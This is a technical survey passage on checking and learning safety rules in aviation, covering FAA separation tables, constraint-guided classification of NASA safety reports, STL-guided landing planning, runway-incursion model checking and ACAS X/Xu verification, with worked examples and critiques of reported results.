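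The rules consist of many nested conditions. For example, the FAA's current *Chapter 8. Offshore/Oceanic Procedures* allows 10 minutes between supersonic aircraft if both are in level flight at the same Mach number, or if they are of the same type and both in a cruise climb. In either case, one of several further conditions must also hold. Day and colleagues turned such passages into 15 tables, in which each column gives a combination of conditions and the separation it requires. A program named fusion then checked each table for completeness, consistency and symmetry, for a total of 45 checks.

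The consistency check found problems in three tables. One of them sets the separation in minutes for aircraft flying in the same direction when they are neither both jets nor both supersonic:

| Condition | Column 1 | Column 2 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have reported over a common point | yes | any | |
| Their tracks are the same or diverging | yes | any | |
| Both are on certain routes, such as US–Bermuda | any | yes | |
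| Required separation (minutes) | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Two aircraft on the route from the US to Bermuda can meet the conditions of both columns, and the table then requires both 15 and 20 minutes. The expert went back to the official text and concluded that it was ambiguous. A programmer who wrote the columns as a series of "if" and "else if" statements could easily miss this problem, because the program would always return 15 minutes for these aircraft, since that column comes first.

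The other two inconsistent tables set lateral separation, one in degrees and one in miles. Each contains four overlaps between the general rules and the exceptions for particular routes. For example, two supersonic aircraft above 27,500 feet on the route from the US to Bermuda, outside the airspace with special navigation requirements, need 90 miles of separation under one column and 60 under another. Specialists from the North Atlantic countries had scrutinised the official document, and most of them maintained software that used its rules.

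The completeness check found no errors. Most of the tables had a default value, which makes a table complete automatically but may cover cases it should not. The program listed the cases that the defaults covered, up to 17 for one table, and the expert found nothing wrong with them. The symmetry check also found no faulty table, but the program could prove symmetry for only seven of the 15 tables. For the rest, it listed conditions that a person would have to confirm. In one table, the program could not detect that "x < 58" and "58 > x" mean the same thing.

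Day and colleagues did not check the rules on longitudinal separation in the West Atlantic. The official text had so many problems that they left the separation values undefined.

None of the three checks can detect a wrong number in an otherwise orderly table. One table that passed the consistency check reduces the separation between two jets if the one in front is faster by more than Mach 0.6, or by more than Mach 0.3. Subsonic airliners' cruising speeds never differ that much, and a similar table uses differences between 0.02 and 0.06, so the values were probably meant to be 0.06 and 0.03.

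The formula that determines whether two aircraft are separated, which is not in a table, contains a larger error. It subtracts one flight level from the other and compares the result with a minimum in feet. For aircraft at 35,000 and 33,000 feet (flight levels 350 and 330), it tests whether 20 is greater than 2,000. Taken literally, no two aircraft would ever count as vertically separated under this formula. Running it on one cleared pair that relied on vertical separation, as IMPRESS did with thousands of flights, would have exposed the error.

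The two projects also disagree about the altitude at which supersonic aircraft need more separation, and this is harder to resolve. Day and colleagues require 4,000 feet when at least one aircraft is supersonic and both are above 45,000 feet. The British experts had corrected that altitude from 45,000 to 43,000 feet. For two such aircraft at or near 44,000 feet, the British axioms therefore require 4,000 feet of separation, while the Canadian tables require only 2,000. The projects worked from different documents, so each may have copied its source correctly.

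## Two systems that are given their rules: report classification and landing without a control tower

IMPRESS treated expert-written rules as nearly right and used recorded flights to change them. Two more recent systems keep their rules fixed and use them to change the behavior of a neural model. NASP-T sorts written safety reports into categories, and a planner from Carnegie Mellon lands a simulated aircraft at an airport without a control tower. Both systems penalize rule violations but do not prevent them.

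### NASP-T: rules about which labels go together

*NASP-T* (Al Machot and Al Machot, 2025) uses reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of incidents from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. A report can belong to several categories, such as "runway incursion" and "communication breakdown". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes the text of a report and assigns each category a probability. Ordinary training treats each category separately, so the model may label a report "engine failure" but not "emergency landing", although the two usually occur together.

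The rules in NASP-T state such connections, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The main example is that an engine failure implies an emergency landing, with weight 0.85. In answer set programming, this becomes a weak constraint, which a solution may break at a price:

`:~ label(D, engine_failure), not label(D, emergency_landing). [85@1, D]`

For every report D that has the first label but not the second, the solver adds 85 to the total penalty. (It accepts only whole numbers, so 0.85 becomes 85 here.)

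Experts supplied only some of the rules. Al Machot and Al Machot derived others by counting which labels occur together in the training data, and set the weights from those counts. None of the rules marks a configuration as unsafe, so none is a safety rule in the sense used so far.

The rules enter training in two ways. The first is through extra examples. If a training report has the label "engine failure" but not "emergency landing", the system adds a copy of the report with the second label included. The original stays in the data, so the model sees the same text with contradictory labels. The copy is wrong if, for example, the engine failed while the aircraft was taxiing. Training also gives rare labels extra weight, which favours the copy. If one report in ten has a label, its weight is 9, and the probability of the label that best fits the two contradictory examples is 9/10.

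The second way is a penalty during training. For a rule "a implies b" with weight ω, it is

penalty = ω × max(0, p(a) − p(b))

where p is the model's probability for a label. If the model gives engine failure 0.9 and emergency landing 0.3, the penalty is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. The system averages the penalties, multiplies the average by a chosen strength and adds the result to the ordinary classification error. The model can lower the penalty by raising p(b) or by lowering p(a), whichever label the report supports. It can also avoid the penalty entirely by giving every category the same probability.

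Al Machot and Al Machot tested two pretrained transformers, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa-v3, on 7,077 reports. A report counts as a violation if it gets a rule's first label but not its second. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, while macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Model | Penalty strength | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
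| DistilBERT | no rules | 0.632 | 0.589 | 323 |
| DistilBERT | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.587 | 332 |
| DistilBERT | 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.589 | 101 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.588 | 44 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | no rules | 0.506 | 0.448 | 1,159 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.487 | 797 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0 |

With the strongest penalty, DistilBERT's violations fell by 86% and its accuracy barely changed. The paper's abstract mentions this reduction together with better F1 scores, but the two results come from different models. F1 improved only for DeBERTa-v3 with the weakest penalty, and its violations fell by 31%.

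DeBERTa-v3 had no rule violations because it had become almost useless as a classifier. A model that gave nearly every report the same few common labels would get similar scores, and it would never break a rule as long as those labels were consistent with each other.

Violations can fall without the labels becoming more accurate, because a rule with a weight of 0.85 has exceptions. If 200 test reports describe engine failures and 15% of them did not end in an emergency landing, a perfect classifier would violate the rule 30 times. Al Machot and Al Machot do not report how many violations the correct labels contain, so it is unclear whether 44 is too many or too few. DistilBERT's violations fell by 279 but its micro-F1 did not rise, so the changes may have introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

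### What voluntary reports leave out

Counting labels in ASRS reports also assumes that the reports represent what happens in the air, which the system was never meant to ensure. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it grew out of the December 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514, a plane that hit a mountaintop near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. The reporting system began in 1976 to spread such warnings, and it now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month.

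NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA, which funds the system, says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. A rule with a numerical limit, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, would therefore be hard to learn from these reports.

The selection of reports is a bigger problem for rule learning. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 3% from controllers, so an incident that only the tower noticed is less likely to appear. The FAA offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days, so someone who broke a regulation has more reason to report an incident than someone who only witnessed it. NASA then chooses the "most engaging, pertinent reports" for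 its online database.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 engine failures end in an emergency landing. If pilots report 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, the database will contain 240 engine failures with an emergency landing and 70 without. A program that counts labels will give the rule a weight of 240/310, or 0.77, when the true figure is 0.30. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from which failures pilots report.

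The FAA advises against using ASRS data for distributions or trends in general, but considers it very effective for identifying hazards. A rule learner can follow this advice by treating a report as evidence that an event can happen and ignoring how often that event is reported. World2Rules, however, uses frequency when it deletes rules with less than a fifth of the best rule's support. Applied to voluntary reports, this step would remove rules for incidents that people seldom report, even if those incidents were common.

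### Signal temporal logic and the traffic pattern

Flight tracks can be recorded whether or not anyone files a report. They are numbers that change over time, and signal temporal logic (STL) can express rules about such numbers directly. *Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) used STL to plan landings at an airport without a control tower.

At such airports, pilots fly a rectangular pattern that the FAA recommends. A landing aircraft first flies the downwind leg, parallel to the runway and opposite to the landing direction, at 1,000 feet above the ground. It then turns onto the base leg, perpendicular to the runway, and finally onto the final leg, where it lines up with the runway and descends. Nobody enforces the pattern, and pilots fly their own variations of it. The planner's flight data come from TrajAir, a dataset described in *Predicting Like A Pilot* (2021). The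 dataset covers Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has a single runway and left-hand patterns in both directions.

An STL formula combines inequalities, such as "altitude is at least 900 feet", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. "Always" means at every moment in a given interval, and "eventually" means at some moment in it. "Until" means one condition holds up to the moment another becomes true.

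STL also gives each track a robustness score, which is positive if the track satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For an inequality, the score is the margin by which the inequality holds or fails. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the scores involved, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the rule is that an aircraft on the downwind leg must always stay between 900 and 1,100 feet. If its altitudes are 1,020, 960, 930 and 1,010 feet, the margins to the nearer limit are 80, 60, 30 and 90 feet, so the robustness is 30, the smallest margin. If the third reading were 870 feet, the robustness would be −30, and if it were 300 feet, the robustness would be −600. A true-or-false check would return false for both violations.

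The planner's landing rule is about regions:

`eventually(downwind and eventually(base and eventually(always(final))))`

The aircraft must enter the downwind, base and final regions in that order, and then stay in the final region. The table gives invented margins in metres, which are negative when the aircraft is outside a region.

| Position | Downwind | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −800 | −1,500 |
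| 2 | −300 | 100 | −700 |
| 3 | −900 | −400 | 150 |

On a track that ends, "eventually always in final" means being in the final region at the last position, where the margin is 150. The best margins for the other two regions, visited in the right order, are 200 and 100. The robustness is the smallest of the three, 100. If the aircraft had cut the corner and passed 60 metres outside the base region, the robustness would be −60.

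The formula is a loose version of the real procedure. It sets no time limit, so an aircraft could leave after the downwind leg, return an hour later and still satisfy the formula. It also leaves out other aircraft, although traffic patterns exist to keep traffic orderly.

### Using the score to choose manoeuvres

The planner builds a flight from 30 manoeuvres, each 20 seconds long, that combine speeds, climbs or descents, and turns. Even a 100-second flight has 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible sequences, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates promising sequences more often than others.

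A neural network that imitates pilots provides the first guess. It takes the last 11 seconds of the track and the goal, and predicts the next 20 seconds. The planner matches this prediction to the manoeuvres in the library and gives each one a probability. During the search, it then picks the manoeuvre with the highest value of

U = Q + c₁ × P × √N / (1 + n) + c₂ × H

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the manoeuvre leads to, according to a map of where real pilots flew. P is the network's probability, N is the number of times the search has visited the current situation, and n is the number of times it has tried this manoeuvre there. H is the average robustness of the simulated tracks that follow. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much weight exploration and the rule get.

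Suppose N is 16, both constants are 1, and the search is comparing two manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Q | P | n | H | U without H | U with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Follow the pattern | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Without the rule, the search prefers the shortcut because pilots often take it. The robustness term reverses the choice.

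The search must look several manoeuvres ahead for this to work. In the earlier example, the robustness after position 2 is −700 because the aircraft is still 700 metres from the final region. A shortcut that left it 400 metres from the base region and 200 metres from the final region would score better, at −400. The correct track overtakes the shortcut only at the end, when it reaches 100 and the shortcut remains at −400.

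This method does not force the aircraft to obey the rule. The other two terms can outweigh H, and after the search the planner chooses a manoeuvre at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. If rule-breaking manoeuvres receive 2% of the tries at every step, a six-minute flight of 18 steps has a 30% chance of including at least one. Aloor and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no guarantees.

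They tested the planner on 100 simulated flights. In the table, GoalGAIL is the network described above, and behavior cloning is a simpler one that copies pilots without being given the goal. The first number is the share of flights that reached their goal, and the second is a normalised robustness score.

| Imitation method | Without the STL term | With the STL term |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
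| GoalGAIL | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 |

The abstract's "60% improved performance" apparently refers to the rise from 0.1 to 0.7, an increase of 60 percentage points, or sevenfold. Much of this rise comes from take-offs, where GoalGAIL's success rate went from almost zero to between 0.8 and 1.0. The take-off formula only requires the aircraft to eventually reach its goal region, so the formula's robustness works as a measure of distance to the goal, which a planner could use without any traffic rule.

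Landings are the better test of the traffic pattern. GoalGAIL's success rate, averaged over the four directions of arrival, rose from 0.2 to about 0.58, but it stayed at 0.3 for arrivals from the east. The simulator left out wind. An aircraft that did not correct for a steady 15-knot crosswind would drift about 150 metres during each manoeuvre, enough to miss a region it was meant to enter.

### What followed the planner

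Patrikar's thesis also describes this work, under the heading "known-knowns", meaning rules that people have already written down. The next chapter presents SoRTS, which accounts for the other aircraft that this work left out. SoRTS keeps the tree search but adds a model that predicts what other aircraft will do and checks for collisions. It represents the pattern with a reference path instead of a formula. Wang and colleagues cite the landing planner, but their own rules don't involve time.

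Other researchers have worked on individual parts of the planner. A network that imitates pilots at one airport may learn habits specific to that airport. *ASCENT* (2026) shows a take-off where an earlier model predicts only the usual pattern at the airport its data came from. The new model predicts several different paths, including one close to the actual flight.

Experts also no longer have to write every formula by hand. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a language model translates instructions for a drone into STL. If no flight path can satisfy the resulting formulas, the system may relax those that describe the task. Relaxing a delivery deadline is sensible, but someone has to decide which formulas describe the task and which the system must never relax.

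Temporal formulas can also monitor people. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses patterns with deadlines to check radio procedures. One could write, for example:

`always(instruction implies eventually[0,10](readback))`

Under this formula, the crew must read back (repeat) every instruction within ten seconds. In the paper's example, a crew takes eight seconds to read back an instruction to descend, which would satisfy this formula but break one with a five-second limit. The system stores the time of each observation because the order of events alone does not show whether a deadline has passed.

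A stricter way to combine rules with a neural network is to block actions that break the rules. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) describes "shields", often built from FAA regulations, that filter out a network's unsafe actions during training. A shield would have removed the 2% chance of a rule-breaking manoeuvre in the earlier example, as long as a permitted manoeuvre was always available. The survey finds that research in this area is fragmented and that scalability, robustness and compliance with aviation standards remain problems.

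### Learning temporal rules from flight tracks

The landing formula came from an FAA handbook, but a program can also learn such formulas from tracks. Inseok Hwang's group at Purdue University built TempAD, which learns without labels what normal flights have in common. According to the project page *NASA Big Data Analytics*, the program first groups similar flights. It then searches for the structure of a formula, such as whether to use "always" or "eventually", and fits the numbers so that the formula separates normal flights from unusual ones. One formula for LaGuardia airport in New York requires an arriving aircraft to stay in one area until about three minutes before touchdown and in another from then on. The robustness score shows how normal a new flight is.

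Deshmukh, Sun and Hwang (2019), in *Data-Driven Precursor Detection Algorithm for Terminal Airspace Operations*, extended the method to look for early signs of trouble. Their data included 9,634 arrivals at LaGuardia in April 2016, of which 48 ended in a go-around, meaning that the pilot broke off the landing and climbed away. The learned formula for a normal landing is:

`always[55,60) (1650 × t + 75 × altitude < 123750)`

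Here t counts time steps, and the formula covers the last five of 60. Dividing by 75 gives altitude < 1650 − 22t, a ceiling that descends from 440 at step 55 to 352 at step 59. The paper does not state the unit. An aircraft that climbs away exceeds this ceiling.

A second formula covers the first 55 steps and is meant to predict the go-around:

`always[0,55) (f < 37)`

The quantity f is the rate of climb divided by altitude, multiplied by the square of the speed over the acceleration of gravity. The researchers chose it because it had the highest F1 score of the features they tried. It detected 35 of the 48 go-arounds, with five false alarms, for an F1 of 79.5%. The warnings came an average of seven seconds ahead, about as long as an engine needs to reach full power.

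If a climb counts as positive, as the formula suggests, f can exceed 37 only when the aircraft is already climbing. The supposed warning sign may then be the start of the go-around, which would also explain why it comes so late. Readers can raise this objection only because the formula is short and explicit.

To get earlier warnings, Deshmukh and colleagues replaced the simple classifier with a neural network and added the distance to the aircraft ahead. This version caught 41 go-arounds, again with five false alarms, and gave an average of 11 seconds' notice. But the researchers note that people can't always interpret the network's rule or write it down concisely.

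These formulas describe what is normal at LaGuardia, which is different from what is safe. A go-around is the correct response to an occupied runway, yet the formula classifies it as an anomaly. A risky habit that most crews shared would count as normal. To turn an anomaly formula into a safety rule, someone would have to decide which deviations are dangerous, or label the tracks before learning starts. *Temporal logic learning-based anomaly detection in metroplex terminal airspace operations* (Deshmukh, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group, covers the busier airspace that several neighbouring airports share.

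Newer methods do learn from labels. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) starts with tracks labeled as desired or undesired and looks for a formula that separates them. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) handles conditions that differ between training and use, and adjusts its formulas gradually, much as one trains a neural network. Neither method is specific to aviation, but a formula fitted to 19 days of April traffic at one airport would face such a shift in any other season.

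### When the input is not a clean track

TempAD and the landing planner both work with measured positions, so evaluating a formula takes only arithmetic. Evaluation is much harder when a neural network must first recognise what is happening at each step. Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), tested this harder case on artificial data. Each sequence had 10 to 25 steps, with three images of sound recordings per step, and the system had to decide whether the sequence obeyed a temporal rule.

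The experiment compared a purely neural system with a neuro-symbolic one that was given the rule in advance. Both learned from 800 sequences labelled with the correct answers for every intermediate stage and the final verdict. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Rule | Neuro-symbolic accuracy | Neural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p is false at the step where event r occurs and at every later step | 0.63 | 0.50 |
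| Event s always follows event p | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Event s responds to p between q and r | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The neural system did no better than guessing on two of the three rules. The neuro-symbolic system, which was given the rules, did better, but on the hardest one even it barely beat chance. Lorello and colleagues attribute this mainly to the component that tracks progress through the rule, which fitted the training sequences too closely. The components that recognised images and simple relations did much better, at about 80% and 85% accuracy on that task.

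Even a perfect tracking component would have trouble with such input. If a system judges each step correctly 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all steps right in only 20% of 10-step sequences and less than 2% of 25-step sequences. Not every error changes the verdict, but a single misread step can make a rule with "always" fail. A version of World2Rules that applied temporal rules to facts from a vision-language model would have the same problem.

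## Formal checking in aviation: the Runway Safety Monitor and ACAS X

The planner for landing at airports without a control tower uses its rule to guide the aircraft, but nothing guarantees that the aircraft will follow the rule. For two other aviation systems, researchers stated a requirement, modelled how aircraft move and searched the model for violations. The Runway Safety Monitor is a cockpit alarm for runway incursions, with rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X gives pilots instructions to climb or descend to avoid a mid-air collision, using a table that an optimisation program computed. A learned rule would need the same kind of check, although neither system learned clauses from examples.

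### The Runway Safety Monitor as a finite model

Lockheed Martin designed the Runway Safety Monitor for NASA's research on runway incursions. Each aircraft carries its own copy, which calls that aircraft "ownship" and every other aircraft or vehicle a "target". The monitor covers a zone that extends 220 feet beyond each side of the runway, 1.1 nautical miles beyond each end and 400 feet up. About twice a second, it receives new positions, assigns each aircraft a status and determines whether to sound an alarm.

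The statuses resemble the predicates of World2Rules, but the monitor computes them from measurements. For example, an aircraft is taking off if it is on the ground, aligned with the runway, faster than 45 knots and not slowing down. A table then gives an alarm condition for each pair of statuses. Three of its entries are:

| Ownship | Target | The alarm sounds if |
|---|---|---|
| Taking off | Taxiing | The distance is closing and the target is on or near the runway |
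| Taking off | Taking off | They are less than the minimum separation apart in the same direction, or closing from opposite directions |
| Landing | Flying across | The target is in the landing path and closer than the minimum separation |

Siminiceanu and Ciardo (2006), in *Formal verification of the NASA runway safety monitor*, checked whether two aircraft could get closer than the minimum separation of 900 feet without an alarm.

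Model checking needs a finite number of states, so the model divides the zone into a grid of cells and speed into a few levels. A state records each aircraft's cell, speed and status, whether the alarm is on, and which step the monitor is carrying out. At each update, an aircraft can either stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, because the cells are 900 feet wide and updates come every half second, so an aircraft would have to fly faster than sound to skip a cell.

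The model also allows impossible flights, such as an aircraft that jumps back and forth between two cells. These extra movements cannot hide a real missed alarm, but they can produce missed alarms that would never happen, so a person has to review each scenario. However, the researchers had to rewrite the alarm conditions for the grid, and a mistake there could hide a real missed alarm. For instance, they replaced "the distance is closing" with a comparison of which aircraft is in front.

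A model with only movement and statuses had from 10¹³ states (one target on a coarse grid) to 6.7 × 10⁴² (four targets on a fine grid). The team's program, SmArT, can handle this many states because it stores whole sets of them in compressed form. Adding the alarm logic required over 2,000 more lines of code and far more memory, so the complete model covers only ownship and one target. SmArT built the smallest version in 76 seconds and the largest in about 13 hours. On equivalent models, one rival program ran out of memory and another explored less than a millionth of the states.

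Siminiceanu and Ciardo cite the few hazards they found among 6.7 × 10⁴² states as strong evidence that the monitor is safe. But that state count comes from the model without alarm logic, and a finer grid would increase it enormously without making the monitor any safer.

### An alarm that never sounds

The basic query, in a logic for branching futures, was:

`EF (detect and track and not sep and not alarm)`

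`EF` means that some sequence of moves leads to a state that meets the conditions in the formula. The condition `detect` limits the query to moments when the monitor is ready to decide, and `track` requires at least one aircraft to be taking off, climbing out, landing or slowing down after landing. The remaining conditions describe two aircraft within 900 feet of each other with the alarm off.

SmArT found such states, but some were harmless because the alarm had already sounded. The researchers therefore asked whether two aircraft could cross the 900-foot limit without an alarm at that moment. In the only scenario that remained, a target flies across the runway at an angle, faster than an aircraft that is landing or climbing out.

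As an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers, suppose ownship is landing at 120 knots on a runway 150 feet wide. Another aircraft at the same height enters the zone from behind and to the left, flying at 176 knots and at 18 degrees to the runway.

| Seconds to collision | Target's distance to the side (feet) | Target's distance behind (feet) | Separation (feet) | In the landing path? |
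|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 | 240 | 369 | no |
| 2 | 187 | 160 | 246 | no |
| 1 | 93 | 80 | 123 | no |

The target is always closer than 900 feet, but it stays behind ownship until they collide, so it is never in the landing path ahead. The alarm requires both conditions, so it does not sound. Siminiceanu and Ciardo suggest making distance alone sufficient for this pair of statuses. In the example, the alarm would then sound only three seconds before the collision, because the zone extends just 220 feet beyond the runway's edge.

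A broader query tested whether two aircraft could reach a dangerous state without any earlier alarm. In one scenario, the monitor ignores two aircraft taxiing close together. One of them then lines up and accelerates while the other stays nearby, and no alarm sounds because the distance between them isn't shrinking. If it shrinks later, the alarm may come too late for the pilot to escape.

Ground vehicles made this worse, because the monitor classified them as taxiing at any speed. A truck could speed along the runway close to an aircraft taking off and never count as a conflict, as long as the gap did not shrink. The designers removed this exception after seeing the results. The remaining scenario requires a target to zigzag in front of an accelerating aircraft at a constant distance, which would be extremely difficult even for a saboteur.

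Flight tests at several airports had not revealed these problems. The study took about nine person-months, six of them spent deciding how to model the system. It did not check for false alarms. Its requirement used the monitor's own 900-foot threshold, a distance an aircraft at 140 knots covers in under four seconds, so it could not show whether the threshold was too small.

### ACAS X and its table

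The FAA began developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry. The version of ACAS X for airliners gives only vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

ACAS X's designers modelled encounters as a sequence of random movements and assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each instruction. An optimisation program then computed a score for every instruction in every situation on a grid. In flight, ACAS X looks up the surrounding grid points, interpolates between their scores and normally gives the instruction with the highest score. Because each instruction also has a penalty, the highest-scoring option may carry slightly more risk but disturb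 the pilot less.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analyses a table that covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of position, speed and previous instruction. Simulating every possible future from each combination was not feasible, so the researchers worked out where each instruction is safe, proved the result correct, and compared the table with it.

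### The safe region for a climb instruction

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other, both level, and ownship receives the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity (*g*/4) or more, about 8.04 feet per second squared. At the minimum acceleration, ownship takes 25/8.04 = 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed. By then it has climbed 39 feet, against the 78 feet it would have covered at full climbing speed. After that, its height is

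height = 25 × t − 39

The intruder, as the other aircraft is called, comes within 500 feet horizontally at t = (r − 500)/c, where r is its current distance and c the closing speed. Ownship must be more than 100 feet above it by then, and it keeps climbing afterwards. If h is the intruder's height relative to ownship now, the instruction is safe when

h < 25 × (r − 500)/c − 39 − 100

For a distance of 12,500 feet and a closing speed of 800 feet per second, t is 15 seconds and the limit is 236 feet. An intruder at the same altitude is inside the safe region, but one 300 feet above is outside it, because ownship could climb to 336 feet and pass only 36 feet away. If both had stayed level, they would have passed 300 feet apart.

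The formula applies once ownship has reached its climbing speed. If ownship is already descending, it sinks further before it climbs, and the boundary of the safe region follows this dip. The researchers also allow for a pilot who reacts late and may move in the wrong direction in the meantime, which changes the limit a great deal:

| Pilot's response | Ownship's height after 15 seconds | Where the intruder must be now |
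|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 336 feet | Less than 236 feet above |
| Level flight for 3 seconds, then complies | 261 feet | Less than 161 feet above |
| Accelerates downwards at *g*/3 for 3 seconds, then complies | 49 feet | More than 51 feet below |

When the intruder is at the same altitude, the instruction passes under the first two assumptions and fails under the third. A claim that the instruction is safe therefore means little unless it states the assumption about the pilot.

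*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem in a compact form, here with words for some of the symbols:

`(init and L) implies [((advisory; ?L or skip); acc; motion)*] nocol`

L is the safe region, and the star means that the cycle inside the brackets can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues a new instruction that passes the test L or leaves the current one in place. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft move. According to the theorem, if the aircraft start inside L, no near-collision (`nocol`) occurs. The proof shows that following a safe instruction keeps them inside its region, so they are still safe when the next cycle begins.

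In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used two versions of L. One requires separation at every future moment, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate. The other uses direct formulas like the one above, which a computer can evaluate billions of times. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the two versions are equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that derives the direct formulas automatically.

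### Where the table and the safe region disagreed

A grid point counted as a counterexample if the table's instruction failed the test but another available instruction passed. With a three-second pilot delay, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points. The other 97.7% is not all safe advice, because it includes points where no instruction passes. The 2016 paper also reports about 15 billion counterexamples, but among only the roughly 196 billion points with no previous instruction, or close to 8%.

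In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet above ownship, and they are closing at 200 feet per second. Ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second and the intruder is descending at 25. The table's instruction is "do not climb".

| After 20 seconds | Ownship's height (feet) | Intruder's height (feet) | Vertical gap (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship keeps climbing | 660 | 100 | 560 |
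| Ownship levels off | 68 | 100 | 32 |

Without the instruction, ownship would cross the intruder's altitude while the two aircraft were still far apart and pass well above it. If it obeys, it levels off almost exactly where the intruder will be. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already addressing it. In a similar case, Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve that part of the system.

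The designers objected that most of the counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often begins with a mild instruction and strengthens it later, but the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the initial instruction forever. The researchers therefore defined a "safeable" instruction as one that is safe or that a later instruction can still make safe. The test checks whether, from the highest and lowest paths that ownship could have followed by the time of the next instruction, the strongest follow-up instruction in either direction would prevent a near-collision.

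Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions about delay and acceleration. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above ownship and sinking faster. The table's advisory is for ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest follow-up, a descent at 2,500 feet per minute, cannot get ownship out of the way in time, but an initial instruction to climb would have worked.

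These results cover only the grid points. Between them, interpolation can select an instruction that is best at none of the neighbouring points. For example, "climb" might score 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" 0 and 10, and "level off" 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so "level off" is selected. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, even though the theorem about the safe regions is proved.

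### Neural versions of the table

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, also gives instructions to turn. Its tables take up several gigabytes, so researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce them. The best-known set has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network receives five measurements, such as distance and speed, and scores five options: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict". The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

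A verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. Suppose a toy network has one input x, and its scores are

clear of conflict = 1 + max(0, x − 0.5)

weak left = max(0, 0.5 − x)

If x is between 0 and 1, the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 1 and the score for "weak left" is at most 0.5. The network therefore never chooses "clear of conflict" in that range, and no one has to test individual values. Real networks are harder to check because each max function splits the problem into two cases, and 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them separately.

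Guy Katz and colleagues first verified these networks with an SMT solver. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in the field, and it is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists ten properties and 186 tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Some of these tasks originally took days or did not finish. But *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes the networks as an early prototype, so verifying them provides little evidence about equipment in service.

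Some recent verification methods provide more than a yes-or-no answer about whether a network satisfies a property. Verifiers can contain errors, so some output a proof that another program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes these proofs smaller and uses ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates a property.

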